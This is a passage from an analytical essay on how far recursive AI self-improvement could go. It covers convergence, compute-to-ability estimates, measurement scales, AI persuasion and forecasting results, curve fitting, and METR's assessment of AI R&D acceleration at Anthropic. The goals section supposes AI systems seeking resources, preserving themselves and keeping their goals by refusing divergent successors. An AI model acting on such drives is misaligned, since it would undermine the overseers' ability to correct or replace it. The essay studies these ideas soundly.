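Later work disagrees about how far the similarity extends. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds similarity in the overall structure of relations as well as in local neighbourhoods, but it is much weaker when the test demands closer agreement about distances. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring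 a single underlying reality from similar representations, since some of them may reflect spurious correlations.

This is only indirect evidence about self-improving systems, because people built the models, often from similar designs and overlapping data, and none of the models produced its own successors. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' shared preferences and the hardware lottery may explain part of the similarity. They also expect special-purpose systems to differ, much as Yampolskiy does.

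Representations also reflect what a model perceives more than what it does. The evidence comes mostly from vision and language, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) calls the extension to models that predict the effects of actions "largely unexplored". Yampolskiy's claim is also about design, but Huh and colleagues found similar representations in networks with different architectures. Two systems may therefore come to represent the world in much the same way without sharing a design.

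### Capability and goals

Yampolskiy also suggests that the systems' goals would converge, because they would all try to gather resources and preserve themselves. But these are means that serve almost any final goal. A system whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to restore coral reefs both need electricity and computers, and might well compete for them. The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in 2012, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that capable systems would also try to preserve their current goals. The theorem-prover would have a reason not to build a successor that cared about reefs, because it would expect that successor to prove fewer theorems. If Omohundro is right, self-improvement could bring the two systems to the same level of capability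 while keeping their final goals different. Yampolskiy speculates that converged systems in distant parts of the universe could cooperate without communicating, because each could predict the other by simulating itself. That would require them to share their goals as well as their architecture.

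## What could a system at the limit do?

Suppose someone proved that AI software could improve by exactly 6 orders of magnitude on today's chips. We would then know the limit of effective compute on those chips, but the final system might be slightly better than the best human scientists or far beyond their understanding. To predict its ability, we would also need to know what the extra compute would improve and whether that would help with the tasks we care about.

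### From computing power to ability

In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt starts with AI systems that can already do all of an AI company's research. He guesses that each further tenfold rise in effective compute from better software would allow 3 times as many copies, each thinking 1.25 times as fast and ranking 20 times higher among human professionals.

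Moving from the 1,000th best software engineer to the 100th best is a tenfold rise in rank. To extend this scale to a system that is already the best, Greenblatt imagines a larger pool of engineers to compare it with. Another tenfold rise would then make the system as good as the best engineer across ten Earths.

Over 6 orders of magnitude, the number of copies rises by a factor of 3⁶ = 729, speed by 1.25⁶ = 3.8 and rank by 20⁶ = 64 million. Greenblatt rounds these factors to 1,000, 4 and 100 million. In his example, an AI company begins with 20,000 AI researchers, each about as good as the tenth-best human in the field and 50 times as fast. It ends with 20 million that think 200 times as fast as people, equivalent to 4 billion researchers, all better than any human.

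Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought use this estimate to picture the result of their simulated software explosion. They assume that the median technical employee of a leading AI company ranks about 1,000th in the world, so the step from that employee to the world's best expert covers 3 orders of magnitude of rank. A gain of 8 orders of magnitude is therefore about 2.7 such steps beyond the best human expert.

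Greenblatt prefers to measure ability in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's abilities spread around the average. In a profession of 2 million people, the best person is about 5 standard deviations above the median. He guesses that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 1.2 standard deviations, so six such increases would add 7.2. Since the AI would start slightly below the best human, it would finish about 6 standard deviations above the best human and 11 above the median.

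The two versions describe the same millionfold gain very differently. Measured by rank, the final system would be as good as the best person in a typical research field across a million Earths. Measured on a normal curve, it would be 11 standard deviations above the median, a level someone would reach about once in 10²¹ Earths. Greenblatt thinks human variation probably runs out at 7 to 9 standard deviations. If so, neither description can be literally true.

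His evidence for the rate of gain also varies a lot:

| Evidence | Standard deviations per order of magnitude |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on entrance and school exams | about 1 |
| OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 on programming and maths contests | about 1 |
| A training run of the Go program AlphaGo Zero | 2 to 4 |
| Human brain size and IQ | 2 to 6 |

In the brain estimate, a brain 12% larger than average (one standard deviation) goes with an IQ about 0.3 standard deviations higher. Twenty such steps make a brain about ten times as large and correspond to an IQ about 6 standard deviations higher (20 × 0.3). The result falls to 3 if a tenfold rise in computing power allows a brain only about three times as large, with the rest used for more data. Greenblatt gives this comparison little weight, but it raises his estimate somewhat.

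A millionfold gain amounts to between 6 and 36 standard deviations, depending on which row is right. The exam scores also come from within the human range, and Greenblatt warns that returns could diminish sharply just above it. His description of the piece as "more speculative and confusing than my typical posts" seems right.

With that warning, his rates show what Davidson and Houlden's range of software ceilings would mean:

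| Distance to the ceiling | Copies | Speed | Gain in ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 OOMs | 700 times | 4 times | 7 standard deviations |
| 11 OOMs | 180,000 times | 12 times | 13 standard deviations |
| 16 OOMs | 43 million times | 36 times | 19 standard deviations |

Greenblatt made his estimate for 6 OOMs, so the other two rows extrapolate it well beyond its intended use. Nobody knows what a gain of 19 standard deviations would look like, or whether the measure still means anything so far outside the human range.

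### How the choice of scale changes the verdict

Chess players use Elo ratings, and Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. A lead of 400 Elo points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. Suppose that a program gains 400 points a year while its opponent stays the same, and ignore draws:

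| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 2 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 3 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The program's progress is linear in Elo and exponential in odds, while its share of wins has almost levelled off by the second year. Ord complains that papers describe chess programs as improving "only" linearly, unlike AI in other fields, when the same data would support calling the improvement exponential.

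Taking a logarithm changes the shape of the curve but not whether it has an upper limit. If strength grows without limit, so does its logarithm, though much more slowly. But the share of games won can't exceed 100%, however strong the program becomes. So two people can agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether its ability has an upper limit, if they measure it differently.

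They could disagree in the same way about Ord's example of a system whose mean time between failures goes to infinity while its share of correct answers rises only to 100%. He compares this to Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of black holes, in which a quantity became infinite at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity came from his choice of coordinates.

The research organisation METR publishes a popular measure of AI progress called the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a system can complete, measured by how long they take humans. Ord notes that even an infinite time horizon would show only that the system can do the kinds of computer task in METR's test with perfect reliability. The system might still lack creativity or be bad at learning from a few examples, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computing power.

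Changing the scale used to measure intelligence can also make steady progress look like an explosion. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) shows this with an imaginary world that contains only chess. Suppose perfect play counts as an intelligence of 1 and the best program has an intelligence of *t* at time *t*, so it improves steadily and becomes perfect at time 1. If the same program is scored by 1/(1 − I), where I is its original score, it scores 10 at time 0.9 and 100 at time 0.99, and its score goes to infinity as time approaches 1, even though it plays the same moves.

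Hutter finds the original scale more natural, because a rise of 0.001 anywhere on it seems like a small improvement. But he adds that a tiny difference near the top could decide which of two systems survives or gains power, just as a fraction of a second can decide a race. So scores can have a maximum even if a slightly higher score has very large consequences.

### Speed and intelligence

Two of the three gains in Greenblatt's translation are in speed and numbers, and Hutter doubts that either is the same as intelligence. He imagines a society of software minds in a simulated world and asks what happens when the society gets more computing power.

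If the minds and their world speed up equally, the minds notice no change, except that the universe outside seems to slow down. If only the minds speed up, they can think for longer about each observation. This should improve their decisions, though there may be a limit to how much more thinking helps without new information. If only the world speeds up, the minds get more information before each decision but have less time to think about it.

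The extra computing power could also pay for more minds. Each of them would be no more intelligent than before, though a larger society might produce more inventions a year. Hutter sees no clear sign that decisions get better as more people take part in them. (Ant colonies do seem more intelligent than ants, but he doesn't find it obvious that this continues as a colony grows.)

By this standard, a thousand times more copies and four times the speed would be an enormous increase in labour, but only the rise in rank or standard deviations would be an increase in intelligence. That rise is the part of Greenblatt's estimate with the weakest support. The distinction between labour and intelligence is less sharp in practice, since a research team with a deadline benefits from speed even if speed doesn't count as intelligence.

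Hutter also asks whether intelligence has an upper bound. It does on the measure he devised with Shane Legg, and he accepts that at face value this rules out an intelligence explosion. But the bound could be so far above human intelligence that people would still see an explosion. If people are already near the bound, the most advanced systems could differ from us only in speed and knowledge. We could then understand their activities by recording them and playing them back in slow motion. If people are far below the bound, we wouldn't understand the recording even when it was slowed down.

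He thinks it unlikely that humans are near the upper limit of intelligence. Humans are more intelligent than dogs, not just faster, and he knows of no good argument that the scale ends shortly after us. But he can't rule out that we are near the limit, because humans may be better at achieving their goals than they look. People have often dismissed behaviour as irrational and later found that it served its purpose quite well.

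### Tasks with their own ceilings

On some tasks, more intelligence stops improving performance well before any general limit on intelligence is reached. Hutter's simplest example is tic-tac-toe, where a player who never loses has nothing left to learn. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but it is far beyond any real computer. Hutter thinks the universe may contain enough matter for a perfect chess player, though probably not for a perfect Go player. A self-improving system could therefore keep getting closer to perfect play in both games indefinitely.

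Even an enormous increase in computing power may help little with a computationally hard problem. If planning the best delivery route takes twice as long for each extra stop, all 32 orders of magnitude in Forethought's total would let a system handle only 106 more stops, unless it found a better method.

Physical experiments impose a different limit, because thinking faster doesn't make patients recover or crystals grow sooner. Suppose that developing a drug takes one year of thought and four years of trials. Researchers who think 200 times as fast finish the thinking in about two days, so the project takes four years instead of five. They might shorten the trials by choosing better experiments, running more at once or replacing some with simulations. Greenblatt expects a lot from such improvements. He gives his 20 million AI researchers about a 50% chance of achieving, within a year, progress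 as transformative as extreme versions of atomically precise manufacturing (building things atom by atom). He says he is very uncertain and could easily change his mind.

Chaotic systems, in which small errors grow rapidly, limit prediction even when the forecaster understands them perfectly. Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every 1.5 days. If new instruments make the starting measurements a thousand times more accurate, the errors need about ten doublings to return to their old size, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so the forecast stays useful for about 15 days longer. A millionfold improvement adds about 30 days. If errors doubled every 3 days instead, the gains would be about 30 and 60 days, but each further thousandfold improvement would still add only about 30.

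A limit on one task may not restrict a system much, since there is often another way to reach the same goal. A system that can't predict next month's storms could still design better flood defences. Greenblatt makes this argument about AI systems in general, and it is a good reason not to infer from a list of unpredictable things that a system's overall abilities would be limited to a low level.

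### How close are people to the ceiling?

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that people already perform some important tasks nearly as well as possible. They predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, even a system at the limit would have little advantage at these tasks. Results from 2026 cast doubt on both predictions.

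On persuasion, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message and rated it again. The table gives the rise in agreement compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated:

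| Persuader | Rise in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 to 14 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, researched them for about eight hours each and could win £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they used more facts, but they seemed only slightly more persuasive, and the difference could have been due to chance. Hackenburg and colleagues assessed 275 people individually, and none had an estimated persuasive effect as large as the AI's.

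The last row of the table is the most useful for finding the ceiling. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Narayanan and Kapoor could take this as support for their view, since it suggests the AI could not use 50 words better than a champion debater. But real AI systems don't have to write at human speed. At full speed, the AI's lead over the coached debaters was almost as large as the debaters' lead over random members of the public, so people are clearly not at the ceiling for persuasion by text.

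The tie doesn't show that champions do as well as possible with short messages either, since a later model could do better under the same restrictions.

These experiments measured opinions just after a conversation, so they don't show that AI can persuade people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested behaviour, and found AI more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. A donation costs the giver money, but many people would say that giving to a children's charity serves their own values, so the result weakens the prediction but doesn't directly refute it.

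Forecasting has changed even faster. In February, Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting competitions, reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI could overtake them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI had matched superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters, on the institute's own questions. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup against hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth, with people third and fourth.

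However, we would also expect parity if the best people and the best AI systems had reached the same ceiling. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written before the September win by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares tournament successes to exhibition results and says they don't prove equality. To refute Narayanan and Kapoor, AI would have to pull well ahead of the best people and stay there.

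Forecasting scores can make a useful advantage look small. Suppose that a candidate has a 70% chance of winning, given everything anyone could find out. A common scoring rule takes the squared difference between the forecast and the result, so lower is better. Even a perfect forecaster, who says 70%, has an expected score of 0.21, and one who says 60% does almost as well, at 0.22. But if a betting market also puts the chance at 60%, the perfect forecaster can pay 60 cents for a bet worth 70 cents on average, an expected profit of about 17%. Whether people are near the ceiling in forecasting therefore depends on whether one measures score or profit.

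The floor can move because it depends on what the forecaster can find out. Telling the Future describes an AI that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another, and estimates that AI can do a week of the author's research in half an hour. A forecaster with more facts may be able to put the candidate's chance at 90% or 40% instead of 70%. As with the persuasion result, the AI's main advantage seems to be how much information it can handle. It still can't find out what nobody knows yet, such as a scandal that breaks two days before the vote.

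Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the co-founder of FutureSearch expects AI to surpass his company's own superforecaster, though he sells forecasts and so has a financial interest in that claim. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, experts think AI is still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Governments and companies need answers to such questions before they choose a policy, but a good record on ordinary questions doesn't show how much better than people an AI could become at conditional ones.

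## Can early progress show where the process will stop?

AI systems already help to build their successors, so researchers can measure the early part of the process while it happens. But extending the measured curve may not show where the process will stop, because processes with very different endpoints can look almost identical until one nears its limit.

### Two curves that start alike

Imagine two processes that follow the logistic equation and start at level 1. One has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 10,000. At level A, each grows at its unrestricted rate multiplied by 1 − A/K, where K is the ceiling. The table gives growth rates as a percentage of the unrestricted rate:

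| Level | Growth rate with a ceiling of 100 | Growth rate with a ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.99% |
| 5 | 95% | 99.95% |
| 20 | 80% | 99.8% |
| 50 | 50% | 99.5% |

At level 5 the growth rates differ by only 5%, although one ceiling is 20 times that level and the other 2,000 times. The levels are even closer, with the low-ceiling process at 4.8 when the high-ceiling process reaches 5.0.

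Current measures of AI are nowhere near that precise. METR measures a model's time horizon, which here means the length of task it completes half the time. METR's 95% interval for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. To tell the two curves apart at level 5, METR would have to distinguish a time horizon of 5 hours from one of 4.8.

Combining readings from many systems reduces the error, but estimating a ceiling magnifies whatever error remains. Suppose a forecaster plots growth rate against level and extends the line to the point where growth is zero. Exact readings from the process with the low ceiling are 0.99 at level 1 and 0.95 at level 5, and the line through them correctly reaches zero at 100. A reading of 0.98 at level 5 would move the estimate to about 400, and a reading of 0.92 would move it to 58. If the reading were 0.99, the line would be flat and there would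 seem to be no ceiling.

Under this equation, a forecaster who can measure growth rates to within 5% will notice a ceiling only if it is less than about 20 times the current level. Davidson and Houlden's lowest estimate for the software ceiling is a million times the starting level. (The self-training loops described earlier are easier to forecast because they slow down from the first round.)

### Why better measurements would not be enough

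Even with perfect readings, the predicted ceiling depends on which equation the forecaster chooses. The Gompertz curve, another standard S-shaped curve, often describes the growth of tumours. Its growth rate falls by a fixed amount each time the level doubles. It fits the same two readings, 0.99 at level 1 and 0.95 at level 5, as well as the first curve does, but gives a ceiling of about 2 × 10^17 instead of 100.

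Toby Ord makes a more general version of this point in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Whether growth is singular depends on the whole curve, so measurements over a finite range can neither confirm nor rule it out unless one assumes a particular form. A pair of invented processes shows how badly a forecaster could go wrong:

- One process grows at the rate A² until it reaches 1,000, then at the rate 1,000·A. Up to level 1,000 it seems to be heading for infinity at time 1. After that it is an ordinary exponential and stays finite forever.
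- The other grows at the rate A until it reaches 1,000, then at the rate A²/1,000. It looks like an ordinary exponential for 6.9 time units, and one time unit later it has gone to infinity.

Anyone who measured these processes only up to level 1,000 would get both of them wrong, however good the data.

Rising growth rates do not prove that growth is singular either. In one of Ord's examples, capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If the pattern continues, capability grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), where t is in months. After two years it is about three trillion times its starting value, but it remains finite at every date.

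If each 1% rise in capability adds more than 1% to the speed of improvement, Ord counts that as limited evidence for an explosion. He would also look at whether this effect is getting stronger and how far the generation time can fall. But near the borderline between two kinds of growth, he expects it to be extremely hard to tell which is under way, because the measurements are rough and small differences change the outcome.

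Evidence about the endpoint is harder still to get, because until a process gets there, all the data come from lower levels.

### Predicting a more intelligent mind

One could also try to work out what a more capable system would do next, rather than extend a curve. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, argued that such predictions have a basic limit. Anyone who could always predict a stronger chess program's next move could play that move and be as strong as the program, so a weaker player must sometimes fail to predict the program's moves. The problem is worse in research, because anyone who could fully describe a smarter system's next discovery would already have made it.

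Eliezer Yudkowsky replies that one can often predict the outcome without predicting the choices that lead to it. An amateur who plays a strong chess program can't predict its moves but can be confident of losing. This prediction relies on knowing the program's goal and how much better it is than the amateur at achieving it.

This answers Vinge on direction. If a system is trying to build a better successor and is better at AI research than people, it will probably find improvements they missed. But the chess prediction also depends on a record of games between players of known strength, and nobody has a comparable record for rating how hard it is to find the next AI design. Skill doesn't always decide the result, either. Even the most intelligent player can only draw against a perfect opponent at checkers. So a forecaster who knows that a system will do as well as possible still has to find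 out what the limit is.

The reply is more useful for upper bounds. A chess program can't win by moving a bishop like a knight, and no machine can collect more energy from the Sun than the Sun gives off. We can rely on such limits without guessing the system's plans, but they are so high that they leave the endpoint almost entirely open. Vinge's argument matters for the lower ceilings set by particular technologies. A superintelligent engineer might find a way past the limits of silicon chips that nobody has thought of, or it might find that there isn't one. Our failure to imagine a way is weak evidence about which would happen.

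### How fast is Anthropic's AI improving?

The most detailed measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

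Their main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only part of the uncertainty. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other analysis choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4.

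METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled, that means it would have risen to only 1.2 times the old pace without AI. People remain in charge of the work. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI speeds them up mostly as an assistant, and METR found that it can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

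Other estimates of the same company's progress vary a good deal:

- In April, Anthropic calculated the effect of Mythos Preview on its trend in several ways. If the trend changed at Claude Opus 4.5, later progress was 1.86 times as fast as earlier progress. If it changed one model later, at Opus 4.6, the figure was 4.28.
- In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version of the same document was less sure, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators.
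- In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document that accompanied its release, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. This stopped short of finding a doubling.
- The system card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

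These differences come largely from the analyst's choices about which models to include and where to assume the trend changes. They are much larger than the 5% gap between the two logistic curves at level 5.

The choice of benchmarks also matters. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd compares Anthropic's index with Epoch's original. His best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding and agentic tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the high end of Epoch's. He would watch Anthropic's, because coding agents are more important for starting a feedback loop. But METR warns that Anthropic's index favours tasks with easily checked answers and could exaggerate the real improvement. Self-training also works best on such tasks, so rapid progress on them is weak evidence about the ceiling in fields that depend on judgement.

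Outsiders can't resolve these doubts, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists details of bottlenecks among the redactions, which would probably have been the most useful part for anyone interested in the endpoint. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but says that revealing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster.

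### What a doubled pace implies

If METR's central estimate is right, the simplest interpretation is that AI has made the old process run twice as fast without changing its course. Ord's example of this kind of change is a tenfold speed-up, in which a company makes a decade of ordinary progress every year but the shape of the curve stays the same. The process would then end at the same level, but sooner.

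However, the doubling could be the start of continuing acceleration. Davidson and Houlden count a year of progress at the recent rate as one order of magnitude of effective compute, so two years' progress in one year would be a hundredfold rise. If the pace doubled during that rise, a power law that fits both numbers has an exponent of 1 + log(2)/log(100), or about 1.15. Under that law, capability would become infinite in less than a year and a half. If the pace instead rose by a factor of 1.4, METR's all-developer figure, the same calculation gives about three years, and a factor of 1.1 gives over ten.

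None of these dates is trustworthy, because the power law behind them was an assumption. An exponential that switched to a faster rate in late 2025 fits the same data but never becomes infinite. A curve that levels off after growing another twelve orders of magnitude also fits.

The acceleration also has a plausible temporary cause. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of an earlier METR update, attributes much of the recent rise in time horizons to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed. Companies could increase spending on it very quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets, but not once it became a large part, so the analysis predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. METR itself thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

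Surveys of employees add little evidence. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. They came from informal polls, and making each worker faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

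Estimates differ on how much employees' productivity gains speed up the company's overall progress. When employees reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that making researchers work about 5 times as fast would be enough, and cites another model that implies 8 times.

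These guesses correspond roughly to values of p, the parameter in Davidson and Houlden's simulation for how strongly extra labour speeds up progress. If a 5-fold increase in labour doubles the pace, p is 0.43. If it takes a 40-fold increase, p is 0.19. Both values fall within the range they used, 0.15 to 0.6. Better data from inside companies could narrow that range and improve forecasts of the pace, but someone would still have to supply the simulation's ceiling.

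### Is the feedback loop too weak to sustain itself?

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, argued in September 2026 that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That would put the multiplication factor, a concept Yudkowsky borrowed from nuclear physics, between 0.1 and 0.2. If the factor stayed in that range, each unit of improvement from human research would grow to a total of 1.11 to 1.25 units before the loop stopped.

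Part of Naam's case comes from OpenAI's records of how its models perform on real research tasks. Over the first seven months of 2026, the longest tasks the models could complete without human help at 80% reliability were those that would take a person about 15 minutes. July's results were no better than the average for the whole period. At the same reliability, METR's benchmark gave about three hours for Mythos Preview, and Naam estimates four hours for a later OpenAI model. He admits the two sets of tasks are quite different, but thinks benchmarks make AI look much closer to doing research alone than it is.

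These records are good evidence that the loop still depends on people. They don't conflict with METR's findings, because an assistant that needs help every 15 minutes can still make an expert much faster. Naam's figure of 5 to 10 is less well supported. Noah Smith, who published the argument on his blog, calls it cogent but says it rests on many assumptions. Naam agrees that the field needs better data and says he could be wrong.

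A weak self-improvement loop today would show where the process will stop only if the loop stayed weak. The first nuclear reactor also could not sustain a chain reaction for most of its construction. As workers added layers of graphite and uranium, Enrico Fermi's team measured the number of neutrons and correctly predicted which layer would make the reaction self-sustaining, using a reliable theory of how neutrons behave in graphite. AI research has no comparable theory, so nobody can say which improvement, if any, would make its loop self-sustaining. Even Fermi's team could not have learned from those measurements how high the reactor's power would eventually go.

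The loop also depends on people because AI can't yet make the most important contributions alone, though that may change soon. According to Bot Mutiny, METR reports that researchers described "signs of life" of such contributions.

If several generations of models became better assistants but still couldn't make these contributions alone, that would suggest a real ceiling, the kind Ord attributes to limitations in the seed system. A single assessment can't show whether a weakness will last or the next model will overcome it.

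### Would a slowdown reveal the ceiling?

METR found no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, data or computing power that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. Its staff are not confident about this, because their view of the bottlenecks changed several times as they learned more. If they are right and the doubled pace continues, effective compute will grow about another hundredfold in that year without reaching a limit. This is perhaps the most direct evidence about the endpoint from current progress, but it rules out only the lowest possible limits.

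If progress slowed, the cause could easily be something other than a nearby limit. Processor clock speeds rose rapidly until the mid-2000s, then levelled off at a few gigahertz because faster chips became too hot. Manufacturers put several processors on each chip instead, and computing power continued to grow. Someone who measured computing by clock speed could have wrongly concluded that it was close to its limit.

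Percentage growth can also slow sharply when there is no ceiling. If capability starts at 1 and rises by one unit a year, its percentage growth rate falls by 80% by the time it reaches 5. The logistic process with a ceiling of 100 loses only about 4% of its initial growth rate over the same range. An observer who judged by the slowdown would therefore wrongly expect the process without a ceiling to stop first.
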